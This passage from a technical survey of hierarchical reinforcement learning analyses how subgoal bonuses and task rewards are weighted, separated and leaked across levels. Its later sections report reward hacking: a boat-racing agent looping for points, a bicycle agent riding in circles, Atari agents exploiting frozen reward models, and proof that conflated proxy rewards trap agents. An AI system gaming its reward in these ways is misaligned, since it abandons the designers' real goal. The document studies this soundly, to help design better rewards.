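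### Four rooms and four kinds of option

Sutton and colleagues then tried a larger maze with four rooms, four hallways and another field of costly cells. The agent moved in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in each of the other three directions one-ninth of the time. They gave the agent one reward-respecting option per hallway, each with a bonus weight of 1. Most of the learned paths were the shortest, but some took a longer way around the field.

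They compared these options with three alternatives. Shortest-path options had the same four hallways as subgoals but ignored the task reward. Eigenoptions came from an analysis of how the maze's cells connect, and their rewards were also unrelated to the task. The option-critic method, which uses no subgoals, learned its options from the task reward alone.

Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic. Planning with only single moves was slower at first than planning with eigenoptions, but later overtook it and ended slightly above every other method. Sutton and colleagues warn that this last difference may not be significant. They tracked the agent's estimates, some of which ended up higher than the best possible return.

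The comparison with shortest-path options is the most useful for understanding the bonus, because both sets of options aim for the same hallways and differ mainly in whether the task reward counts on the way. The eigenoptions differ in their destinations too, so their result is harder to interpret.

Option-critic's last place is more surprising, since it trains its options only on the task reward. Its policies reached the goal consistently, but it learned accurate values only for the states it usually visited, while the planner drew states from the whole maze. It also rarely produced four distinct and useful options, and some looked random in most of the maze. Sutton and colleagues attribute this lack of variety to the missing bonus, because when stopping in a state is worth no more than the state's ordinary value, an option gains little by reaching any particular place. A bonus of zero can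 therefore be a poor choice too, although the inaccurate values in rarely visited states make it hard to tell how much of the slow planning it caused.

### Mixing the two rewards in deep hierarchical agents

Video games have too many possible states to store a value for each, so researchers use neural networks for both levels. They have usually picked the weight between the two rewards by trying several values and comparing final scores. These comparisons show which weight works best overall, but not how much task reward the low level gives up in any one subtask.

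Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built an influential early example. Its high-level policy, the manager, works with a compressed description of the game that it learns itself, and sets a direction in which this description should change. The low-level policy, the worker, learns to maximise

R + αRᴵ

where R is the return from the task reward and Rᴵ is the return from a subgoal reward for moving in the manager's direction. The manager learns from the task reward alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues called this a softer approach than the reward hiding of the original feudal design.

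"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" tested a worker trained on the subgoal reward alone. This version did better than the other simplified versions but worse than the full agent, whose worker also received the task reward, so some task reward at the low level helped. The paper also varied α, the weight on the subgoal reward, between 0 and 1. In two Atari games, Gravitar and Amidar, agents with a higher α clearly tended to score better. In other games, the best value could be below 1.

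The runs that combined both rewards went no higher than α = 1, so they do not show at what point a larger subgoal reward starts to hurt performance. The worker without task reward may have scored lower because it gave up points to follow the manager's directions, or because it had less feedback and so learned less.

Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, covered the scale more evenly. Their high-level policy picks a part of the screen, or a feature that the network has learned to detect, and the low-level policy receives a reward for making it change. The low level's total reward at each step is

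β × task reward + (1 − β) × subgoal reward

Experiments in four Atari games tested β, the weight on the task reward in the low level's training, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With β = 0, where the low level received no task reward, agents performed very poorly. With β = 1, where it received no subgoal reward, they performed about as well as an ordinary agent without a hierarchy. For the agent that controlled learned features, 0.75 was the best value in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite and was competitive in the other two games. With β = 0.25, agents did worse than the ordinary agent in Q\*bert, a game with frequent rewards.

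The values of β alone don't show how large the subgoal reward was. Dilokthanakul and colleagues capped task rewards at 1 per step, and their formula limits the subgoal reward to 0.05 per step. The high-level policy chose a new subgoal every 100 steps. At β = 0.75, perfect control of the chosen feature for a whole subtask was worth at most 1.7 maximum-size task rewards. At β = 0.25, it was worth up to 15. It makes sense that a subgoal reward this large would do harm in a game where the agent can score often, because the agent gives up more task reward when it pursues something else.

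Dilokthanakul and colleagues explain the failure at β = 0 differently. Their high-level policy could choose from only a few dozen subgoals, too few to describe everything a good player has to do. The task reward lets the low level learn the finer movements that no subgoal covers. If they are right, the low level needs some task reward even when the high level always picks the best available subgoal.

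In a later correction, they reported that an agent without a hierarchy, trained on the sum of the two rewards, did about as well in Montezuma's Revenge as their hierarchical agent. They concluded that the subgoal reward had helped mainly by teaching the network useful features. The results for β are therefore better evidence about how much extra reward helps learning than about how closely a low-level policy should follow its instructions.

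A low level trained without task reward can still perform well. The maze agent in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* eventually reached the same total reward as ordinary Q-learning even when ζ, the weight on the low level's task reward, was 0. The only task reward in that maze came from reaching the target, so a low-level policy that ignored task reward could waste time but could not incur penalties along the way. In a maze with penalised cells on the direct route to a subgoal, the same policy would go straight through them.

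The paper's convergence theorem does not rule this out. It applies to any bounded low-level reward, so it holds for every finite ζ. The low level converges to the best policy for its own reward, and the high level converges to the best choice of subgoals given that policy. If the low-level reward makes crossing a costly field worthwhile, the theorem guarantees that the agent converges to a policy that crosses it.

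### Switching between rewards in NetHack

An agent can switch between rewards as the situation changes, instead of using one mixture for a whole game. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, tried this in NetHack, a game set in a large dungeon, where successful episodes often last more than 10,000 steps. They trained one low-level policy to increase the game score and another to increase the player's health. A high-level policy, trained on the score, chose which to run and for how long, from 1 to 128 steps. This involves the same problem of weighing an intermediate aim against the task as a subgoal bonus does, although neither low-level reward is for reaching a particular state.

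Henaff and colleagues also gave both rewards to a single-level agent as a weighted sum, after trying health weights of 0, 1, 3 and 10. Over 30 billion steps of training, this agent did no better than one that received only the score. They explain that a reward for changes in health discourages the agent from fighting and exploring, because it can lose health doing either. The hierarchical agent used the same two rewards but could turn the health reward on and off, and it scored higher than either single-level agent. It ran the health policy more often when the player's health was low or the player was still inexperienced.

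Henaff and colleagues' smaller game, TreasureDash, makes the mechanism easier to see. The agent has 40 steps. Each piece of gold earns 1, while a staircase earns 20 and ends the episode. Collecting only gold or going straight to the stairs earns 20. The best plan earns 28, by collecting 8 pieces in the first 16 steps and using the other 24 to reach the stairs. The hierarchical agent came close to this. Its gold policy pursued only gold, but the high-level policy learned to stop it after exactly 16 steps. The single-level agents levelled off at lower scores, including one that was tested with six different weights on gold.

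The gold policy's own reward completely dominates its behaviour, and the agent would lose 8 points if the policy ran for the whole episode. It does no damage here because the high level can end it at the right moment, and the agent keeps the gold it has already collected. This would not have been enough in the two-room maze, where an agent that stops halfway across a penalty field has already lost points and still has to get out.

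Henaff and colleagues also trained a hierarchical agent in which every level received only the task reward. It did no better than the single-level agents, so the hierarchy alone was not enough. This fits the poor result for option-critic in the four-room maze.

In another of their tests, ignoring the task reward at the low level helped. The agent had to reach a point on the other side of a wall, and its task reward was the change in straight-line distance to that point. Getting around the wall meant first moving away from the goal, which lost reward. An agent with separate policies for moving in each of the four directions, plus one for the task reward, reached the goal in about 70% of attempts, while the other agents never did. A low-level policy that also received the task reward would have been discouraged from taking the detour, unless its stopping value already reflected what lay beyond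 the wall. Taking the task reward into account on the way to a subgoal therefore helps most when that reward fairly reflects the penalties along the route, as in a field where every step really does carry a penalty of 1.

### Letting the high level choose the mixture

In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained a high-level policy to switch between mixtures of reward functions. It assigns a weight to each function, and the low-level policy maximises the weighted sum until the high level chooses again. The five rewards they used in NetHack were for revealing new parts of the map, returning to an earlier dungeon level, getting better armour, eating, and gaining experience. The reward for revealing the map was also the task reward, so the high level could change the weight on the task each time it chose. With three possible weights per reward, it had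 243 settings to choose from.

To explain why this flexibility matters, Matthews and colleagues cite a result by Fruit and Lazaric from 2017. Over T steps,

total regret = regret in choosing among the low-level policies + T × (V\* − V\*_Ω)

where V\* is the best value per step that any policy can achieve, and V\*_Ω is the best that the agent can achieve with the low-level policies it has. Training the high level for longer does not close the gap between them. If every available low-level policy crosses the costly field, even a perfect high-level policy has to accept the cost. Yan and Lipton's regret guarantee leaves this kind of loss out. In the mazes of Sutton and colleagues the gap was zero, since the planner could always fall back on single moves.

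Matthews and colleagues trained their agent for 40 billion steps. At first it learned more slowly than a single-level agent, a single-level agent with extra rewards, and the method of Henaff and colleagues, but it overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished ahead of all three. Increasing the number of reward functions from two to five generally improved its results but worsened those of Henaff and colleagues' method. That method can pursue only one reward at a time, so each reward has to produce sensible behaviour by itself. A reward for eating, for example, can be useful in a mixture but works poorly as the low level's only reward.

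The comparison with fixed weights is less conclusive. Testing three values for each of the four extra rewards would have meant 81 combinations with several runs each, which was too many to run, so Matthews and colleagues tried the extra rewards one at a time and all together. They may have missed a better fixed mixture. They describe their method as a way of tuning the weights automatically, and avoiding this search is part of its appeal.

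They also question the measure that Henaff and colleagues used in NetHack, because an agent can keep raising its game score by staying on the first dungeon level and killing weak enemies, without progressing through the game. The earlier hierarchical agent's higher score shows that it did better on its own task reward, but not necessarily that it played better. Matthews and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding exploration of the map, which is finite, so an agent must go deeper to keep getting reward.

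Finally, they tested whether their agent did well because its high level looked further ahead. Changing how strongly the high level discounted later rewards had little effect, and even with fairly heavy discounting the agent outperformed a single-level agent that looked much further ahead. They concluded that the benefit came from better exploration, because different mixtures led the agent to try different behaviour. Having many mixtures to try may therefore have helped the high level more than finding the right balance between the task and an intermediate aim.

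## What the level that chooses subgoals is paid

In most of the hierarchical agents described so far, the high-level policy learns from the task reward alone. In these agents, an oversized subgoal bonus can make the route to a subgoal worse, but it doesn't reward the high level for choosing the wrong subgoal. If the bonus also counts towards the high level's score, the high level can raise that score by picking more subgoals, or easier ones, and subgoal rewards come to dominate the plan.

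### Paying for obedience

Rewarding each level separately goes back to 1993, when Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* organised an agent as a chain of managers. Each manager sets a task for the one below it and rewards or punishes the result, and only the lowest level acts in the world. Under a rule called reward hiding, a manager rewards its worker for completing the task it was set, even if that task was a mistake. A worker that fails its task gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve the manager's own goal.

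A manager that sends its worker to the wrong room therefore still has to reward the worker for getting there. The mistake counts against the manager, because its own superior judges it by a different standard. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, that standard is path length. Each manager estimates how many steps its orders lead to, and the estimate excludes the rewards it gives out, so the manager gains nothing by giving orders that are easy to obey.

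In Dayan and Hinton's system, a manager also updates its estimate for a command such as "go south" only if every level below it carried out its instructions. Otherwise, a worker that moved east would change the manager's estimate for "go south", even though the worker had not followed that command.

In a 32 × 32 maze, the feudal agent was slower at first than Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster, and the same pattern appeared after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. By then the workers could carry out many orders, including some that the first goal had never required. However, a worker has to learn to satisfy every order its manager might give, sensible or not. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune either method and advise caution in interpreting the comparison.

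In a hierarchy with more than two levels, only the top manager is rewarded for the task. Each middle manager is rewarded for reaching the subgoal set by the level above, so it chooses the subgoals for the level below that best help it do so. Reward hiding keeps the subgoal reward out of the top-level plan, but every lower-level plan still serves a subgoal.

### Two sets of values in MAXQ

Feudal workers ignore the task reward, so there is little risk of confusing it with their subgoal rewards. Keeping the two separate is harder when the low level learns from both. Dietterich worked out a solution for this case in the late 1990s in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*.

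A MAXQ subtask has a set of permitted actions, a rule for when it ends, and a pseudo-reward, which is a subgoal reward that depends on the state where the subtask ends. A parent subtask can call other subtasks as if they were actions. It values each of them as

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

where V(a, s) is the task reward the agent expects while subtask a runs from state s, and C(i, s, a) is the task reward it expects after that, until the parent i is finished.

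Dietterich's example is a taxi in a small grid. Each action gives a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger gives a reward of 20. In one situation the taxi needs one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick them up, seven moves to reach the destination and one action to put them down. At the top level, the subtask "get the passenger" has a value of −2 and what follows has a value of 20 − 8 = 12, for a total of 10.

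Suppose a designer adds a pseudo-reward of 50 for the pick-up and the agent keeps only one set of values. The top level would then value "get the passenger" at 48 instead of −2, although the task is worth no more than before. Dietterich writes that pseudo-rewards used this way "contaminate" the values throughout the hierarchy, and that the agent then learns a policy for a different task.

MAXQ avoids this by learning two versions of C for each subtask. The first includes the pseudo-reward, and the agent uses it only to choose actions inside the subtask. The second excludes the pseudo-reward and is the only version the parent receives. Both describe the same behaviour, because the agent updates the second version on the assumption that the subtask will keep choosing the actions that look best with the pseudo-reward included, even where the task reward alone would favour others.

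The parent therefore learns how the subtask affects the task reward. If a large pseudo-reward leads the low level to cross penalty cells, the parent's estimate includes all of the penalties but none of the pseudo-reward. The parent can avoid the subtask if it has a better choice. Dietterich proved that, under standard conditions on exploration and learning rates, this method converges with any choice of pseudo-rewards.

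### When the bonus leaks into the plan

In Yan and Lipton's algorithm for numerical feedback, the high level also receives none of κ, which affects its estimates only through the correction for missed subgoals.

To see what this separation prevents, suppose the high level did receive the bonus. Without discounting, its score for a plan would be

task return + κ × (expected number of subgoals reached)

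If every plan has the same number of subgoals and the agent reaches them all, the leak is harmless. With five subgoals in each plan, every score rises by 5κ and the ranking stays the same.

If two plans reach different numbers of subgoals, a reward of κ per subgoal can change their ranking. Suppose one plan reaches two subgoals and earns a task return of 10, while another reaches five and earns 1. Their scores are 10 + 2κ and 1 + 5κ. The first plan scores higher at κ = 2 (14 to 11), they tie at 16 when κ = 3, and the second scores higher at κ = 4 (21 to 18). In general, a plan with more subgoals but a lower task return scores higher once κ exceeds the difference in task return divided by the difference in the number of subgoals.

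That threshold is low compared with the bonuses that make a low level reliable. Yan and Lipton set κ to at least twice the maximum task reward possible in an episode. If such a bonus leaked into the high level's reward, one extra subgoal would outweigh any possible difference in task return. The high level would then maximise the number of subgoals it reached and use task return only to break ties.

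Their design has a second safeguard because every episode has exactly H_h subtasks of equal length. Other designs let the number vary. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model picks subgoals up to a maximum number, and each one ends when the agent achieves it or runs out of steps. *HERAKLES* therefore relies entirely on separating the rewards, and its agent does keep one signal for the overall goal and another for the current subgoal.

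Even when every plan has the same number of subgoals, a leaked bonus can change which plan scores higher if the agent sometimes misses a subgoal. For example, one plan always reaches all five of its subgoals and returns 20. Another always reaches its first four but reaches the fifth only 90% of the time, and it returns 28 on average, which already accounts for the misses. With a leaked bonus of 100 per subgoal, the first plan scores 20 + 500 = 520 and the second scores 28 + 490 = 518. The plan with the lower task return scores higher because the misses are counted twice, once in the task return and again in the bonus.

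With discounting, a leaked bonus would also favour plans that reach their subgoals early, whatever those subgoals do for the task.

The sign of the subgoal reward also matters. Dietterich gave a pseudo-reward of 0 for ending a subtask in a goal state and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending it anywhere else. For a low-level policy in a subtask that always ends, this is equivalent to a bonus of 100 for success. But if the pseudo-reward were added to the high level's reward, a plan that reached five subgoals would get no more pseudo-reward than a plan that reached two. The high level would have a reason to avoid risky subgoals but no reason to add unnecessary ones.

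Some designers let subgoal rewards into the high level's score on purpose. Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has an orchestrator that splits up a task and hands the parts to sub-agents. Its training reward is

λ₁ × reward for creating sub-agents + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + reward for the overall result

Moonshot added the first term because orchestrators tended to fall back on using a single agent for everything. That term alone would encourage them to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards the share of subtasks that are finished. Finishing two out of two therefore scores the same as finishing five out of five. An orchestrator could still raise the share by choosing trivial subtasks. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the overall result counts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent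 Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the public material lacks the detail needed to reproduce the full recipe.

### Scoring plans by comparison

When people give comparisons instead of numerical scores, the high level needs its own feedback. A person who compares two ways of developing the same argument in an essay shows which is better, but not whether the essay needed that argument. Yan and Lipton prove this with two tasks that produce identical low-level comparisons. The first subgoal is worth more in one task and the second is worth more in the other, so any fixed rule for choosing between the subgoals fails in one of the tasks, however many low-level comparisons it uses.

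Yan and Lipton's solution is to ask people to compare whole plans as well. They consider having people either judge a plan by how well the agent currently carries out its parts, or imagine that it carries out every part perfectly. Imagining perfect execution is easier because people don't have to keep track of the agent's abilities, but it rewards the high level for subgoals that the low level may not yet handle well. Their bounds reflect this drawback. Halving the part of the error that depends on low-level data takes about 4 times as many low-level comparisons if people judge current performance, and about 16 times as many if they imagine perfect execution.

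This version of Yan and Lipton's method is also less strict about keeping the bonus out of the high level's score. It adds a feature to each subtask's description that records whether the agent reached the subgoal, with κ as its weight. As written, the formula for scoring whole plans sums the same features, so it would include κ. This does little harm in their setting, because every plan has the same number of subgoals and trained low-level policies rarely miss them. If plans varied in length, the formula would favour longer ones.

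### Two doors and a shortest path

Keeping the bonus out of the high level's score does not guarantee a good policy. Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest return of any policy the hierarchy allows. He calls it recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ guarantees only recursive optimality.

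His example has two rooms joined by two doors. A robot starts in the left room and must reach a goal in the right room, and each move carries a penalty of 1. The first subtask is to leave the left room by either door, and the second is to go to the goal. The goal is 2 moves from the spot just beyond the upper door and 6 moves from the spot just beyond the lower door.

With a pseudo-reward of 0 for both doors, the robot leaves by whichever is closer. If it starts 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one, it takes the lower door and needs 2 + 6 = 8 moves in total, although leaving by the upper door would take only 4 + 2 = 6. The robot makes the same mistake wherever the lower door is closer by fewer than four moves.

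Raising both pseudo-rewards to 100 or 1,000 does not help. The robot still takes the closer door, because only the difference between the pseudo-rewards affects its choice. If they are −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, which are the true values of the states beyond them, the upper door scores −4 − 2 = −6 and the lower door scores −2 − 6 = −8. The robot then makes the right choice from every starting point. Pseudo-rewards of 100 and 96 would work equally well, because they also differ by 4.

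But someone has to know these values. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin, which starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but the repeated solving means it is not always faster than solving the original task without a hierarchy. He suggests an alternative that needs less computation, which is to create several copies of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards and let the parent task choose the copy that works best.

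Another remedy is to make each door a separate subgoal. Dietterich notes that the problem does not arise when a subtask can end in only one state. In Yan and Lipton's maze, the high level chooses the door and can learn from the task reward which one is better. The drawback is that there are more subgoals to learn about.

Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because it lets the agent solve a subtask without considering which parent task called it. The taxi can learn one policy for driving to a location and use it both to fetch passengers and to deliver them. A hierarchically optimal policy might need a different way of driving for each purpose.

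A badly defined subgoal can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer defines the second subtask as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right room. When the robot comes through a door, the nearest way to finish is usually to go straight back. The first subtask then sends it out of the left room again. From all but a few states near the goal, every policy available to the top level loops forever. The top level receives a reward of −1 for each move and no bonus for completing subtasks, so subgoal rewards don't distort its reward, but it has no better subtask to call. Dietterich fixed the loop by counting only reaching the goal as success, and warned that such mistakes are hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

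A high level can also lose return if it has to wait for each subtask to finish. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and chance can push the agent off course. A push can make another subgoal better, but an agent committed to its subtask continues with it. The best committed agent had an expected return of −12. When Liu and Jing let the same policy choose a new subgoal at every step, the return rose to −11, and when they also optimised the high level for choosing at every step, it rose to −8. These returns count only steps, so a leaked bonus doesn't explain the difference between −12 and −8.

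Letting a higher level choose again more often can lower the return in hierarchies with more than two levels. Liu and Jing give an example in which this happens because the subtasks further down pursue different rewards and can make calls that the higher level cannot.

### Choosing among goal functions

In Yan and Lipton's design, the goal function determines which states the high level can choose as subgoals. Suppose it maps "go north" to a doorway that leads to a long corridor, while a hatch beside the doorway leads straight to the exit. The bonus makes the robot reach the doorway, and the high level correctly learns how much task reward follows. But it never learns about the hatch, because none of its choices map to the hatch. Their regret guarantee still holds, since it compares the agent with the best hierarchy that uses the same goal function.

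This loss comes from what the goal function leaves out, not from subgoal rewards dominating the plan. The high level still chooses the subgoals with the highest task return, and its plan would match the best one that its low-level policies could carry out.

Yan and Lipton treat the choice among several candidate goal functions as a bandit problem, in which an agent learns by trial which of several options is best. Before each episode, the agent scores each candidate by its average task return so far, plus a margin for what the agent may still learn. It then runs the candidate with the highest score.

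For example, suppose the margin after n episodes with a candidate is 100/√n. After 100 episodes with each of two candidates, the first has an average return of 20 and the second 24. Adding the margin of 10 gives totals of 30 and 34, so the agent continues with the second. If the second's average stays at 24, its total falls below 30 once the agent has used it for 278 episodes in all, and the agent tries the first again. A candidate whose returns stay low gets fewer and fewer episodes.

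The margin comes from the regret bound, which limits how much a candidate's early results can understate its potential while its low-level policies are still learning. In Yan and Lipton's published corollary, the average loss per episode grows with √K. This must be a slip, because their theorem implies that this average shrinks as 1/√K, and the method needs it to shrink.

The method also needs the margin to be large enough. If C is much larger than the length of an episode, the published regret bound is too small, for the reason given earlier, and so is any margin based on it. The agent could then drop a good goal function just because its low-level policies take a long time to learn. The agent can also at best match the best candidate on the list. Yan and Lipton leave how to learn good goal functions to future research.

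### A penalty for subgoals the agent cannot learn

The high level may need to know more about a subtask than its task reward. It may also need to know whether the low level can reach the subgoal, since there is little point in planning with one it keeps failing at. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that passes this information up without passing on the bonus. A planner uses hand-written rules to assemble sequences of subtasks, and a neural network learns to carry out each one.

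The low level receives a bonus φ for completing its subtask and the ordinary task reward at all other times. For choosing a subtask, the high level receives

- −ψ, if the low level has completed it in fewer than 90% of the last 100 episodes
- the task reward collected during the subtask, otherwise

Lyu and colleagues describe both φ and ψ as large numbers. The high level never receives the bonus, but it receives a large penalty for choosing a subtask that the agent cannot perform reliably.

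SDRL's sharp cut-off can distort the plan. With ψ = 100, suppose a subtask earns 300 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails. At a 90% success rate, the subtask is worth 270 on average, and the high level receives the task reward unchanged. At 89%, it is worth 267, but the high level receives −100. Yan and Lipton's correction for missed subgoals is more gradual because it grows in proportion to the share of misses. SDRL's penalty makes more sense as a way to save training time than as a measure of a subtask's worth.

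Lyu and colleagues tested the system on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch a key for 100 points and open a door for another 300. They set the bonus φ to only 1, which was enough because most subtasks contained no other reward, apart from a penalty of 1 for losing a life. At the high level, ψ was 100, and each reliable subtask had a reward of −10 to encourage short plans. This fixed penalty has the opposite effect to a leaked bonus, because every extra subgoal lowers the plan's score.

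Of the 13 subtasks available, the agent learned ten and used seven in its final plan, all with a success rate of 100%. It dropped two that it could perform but did not need. Three others were too hard to learn, and one reached a success rate of 90% before falling to zero because the neural network's training was unstable. The agent reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million steps, while an earlier hierarchical agent could not do so reliably after 2.5 million. Lyu and colleagues attribute part of the improved stability to using subtasks that were easier to learn than the earlier agent's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards.

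Lyu and colleagues' other experiment better tests how the high level's score affects its plan. A taxi could deliver a passenger and also collect a coupon worth 10. The reward for the delivery started at 50 and fell by 5 after each stage of 2,000 episodes. For the first seven stages, the best plan was to collect the coupon and then deliver the passenger. From the eighth stage on, when the delivery reward was 15 or less, collecting only the coupon was better. Their planner, which looked for the plan with the highest reward, switched plans. An earlier version, whose plans had to end with a delivery, kept delivering the passenger even though this now lowered its return.

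## Subgoal rewards that can be collected again and again

In most hierarchical designs, a low-level policy can collect its bonus only once per subtask. Other agents can return to a subgoal and collect the same bonus again. Small bonuses then add up, so the size of one bonus is a poor guide to how much it will distort behaviour.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can collect a bonus of 0.1 now and again every ten steps. The goal is fifty steps away, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going straight to the goal is worth

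0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Staying to collect the bonus forever is worth

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 1.05

The agent therefore stays, although the bonus is only a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. Collecting a few bonuses and then leaving is no better than staying. Each ten-step delay lowers the value of the goal by about 0.058 but brings in another 0.1. The agent faces the same choice ten steps later, so it never leaves for the goal.

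The agent would leave only if the bonus were below 0.058. In general, this threshold is γ⁵⁰(1 − γ¹⁰). At γ = 0.999 it drops to about 0.009, because postponing the goal barely reduces its discounted value. At γ = 0.9 it drops to about 0.003, because a goal fifty steps away is worth almost nothing after discounting. The threshold never exceeds 0.067, so no discount factor makes a bonus of 0.1 safe in this task.

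In Zhai and colleagues' Pacman experiment, a small reward for survival did far more harm than a larger one for food, probably because the agent can collect the survival reward for as long as it stays alive, while the food pellets run out.

### Agents that kept collecting

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In some later accounts, including the one by Marklund and colleagues, it circles the goal instead. Either way, part of each lap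 took the bicycle towards the goal and earned reward, and the rest brought no penalty.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish the race quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

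DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps toward the real goal. However, OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, which did not directly reward progress around the course. There was little or no task reward for the target points to outweigh, so the case does not show how large a bonus must be to dominate.

In the third case, the agent's reward came from a neural network. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of two short game clips a judge would prefer. They then froze some fully trained reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the agents learned to exploit these models, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

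Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that had to use a ladder to get a key, but climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The reward model gave high reward to states from which it predicted the agent would do well later, and the agent could collect that reward for as long as it stayed on the rung. Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploits of this kind when the judge kept comparing new clips during training.

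Ibarz and colleagues report another case in which a repeated reward outweighed a single loss. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to return to the surface. They had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, and the agent could make up for it by shooting more enemies in the extra time underwater.

### How small a repeatable reward can be

None of these cases measures how small a repeatable reward can be and still ruin a task. Marklund and colleagues answer this question for an artificial task with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

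- **The common state** has a reward of 0. "Move" takes the agent to the subgoal with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- **The subgoal** has a reward of −1. "Move" takes the agent to the goal, and "stay" keeps it at the subgoal.
- **The goal** has a large reward M. Whatever the agent does there, it returns to the common state on the next step.

The task never ends, and the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step. The best policy is to move at every step. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, each round takes 17 steps on average, of which the agent spends 15 in the common state, one at the subgoal and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, so its average task reward is 19/17, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to move to the subgoal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

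Now suppose that the designer trains the agent on a proxy reward that replaces the −1 at the subgoal with a positive number x. An agent that stays at the subgoal earns x per step, while an agent that keeps moving earns x + 20 per round of 17 steps. Staying is better if

17x > x + 20, or x > 1.25

When x is above 1.25, the agent stays at the subgoal forever. It gets more proxy reward than an agent that keeps moving, but its average task reward is −1, the lowest possible.

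The threshold is 20/16 because a trip to the goal and back takes the agent away from the subgoal for 16 steps on average. It gives up 16 payments of x for one payment of 20. In general, the threshold is

x > εM / (1 + ε)

The longer the agent has to wait in the common state, the smaller the bonus needed to trap it. With ε = 1/1000, a bonus of about a thousandth of M is enough. Marklund and colleagues use a bonus of M/20 as their illustration. That bonus traps the agent only if ε is below 1/19, so it would be slightly too small at ε = 1/15.

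### Mixing reward with value

A designer would be unlikely to choose x at random. Marklund and colleagues study proxy rewards that go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal as if it were valuable in itself. They call this conflation and define it using V\*(s), the value of a state under the best policy. In a task that never ends, total future reward can be infinite, so V\* counts only how far future rewards exceed or fall short of the best long-run average.

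A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

The constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, so they do not change the best policy. The important number is β, the degree of conflation. When β = 0.1, the proxy is nine parts task reward and one part value, up to scale and shift.

For M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the numbers are as follows, with values measured relative to the common state:

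| State | Task reward | Value | Proxy reward at β = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgoal | −1 | 16.76 | 1.31 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.85 |

The subgoal has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is only one step away. Mixing in 13% of the value changes the goal's reward by less than 1%, but raises the subgoal's reward from −1 to 1.31. Under this proxy, staying at the subgoal earns 1.31 per step, while always moving earns an average of 1.24. The agent switches to staying once β exceeds about 0.126.

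Theorem 1 extends this result to any minimum degree of conflation above zero. For each such minimum, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that much conflation has an average task reward of −1.

A rough calculation shows why. Since the subgoal is one step from the goal, its value is close to M when M is large and ε is small. Mixing in a share β of that value adds about βM to the subgoal's reward, which an agent that stays there collects at every step. An agent that keeps moving collects M about once every 1/ε steps, or εM per step. Staying wins once βM exceeds εM by enough to make up for the subgoal's cost of 1, so the required β is roughly

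ε + 1/M

With ε = 1/1000 and M = 1,000, this is 0.002, so conflation of just over 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues' proof uses stricter conditions, requiring ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For β = 0.01, it requires M to exceed 90,000, although the trap already works at M = 200 with ε = 1/300.

Making the goal more rewarding does not remove this kind of trap if the subgoal's reward x includes a share of the subgoal's value. A larger M makes being near the goal more valuable, and the conflated proxy rewards the agent for being near it, so x rises along with M. If the designer instead sets x by hand and keeps it fixed, a larger M does make the agent more likely to move on.

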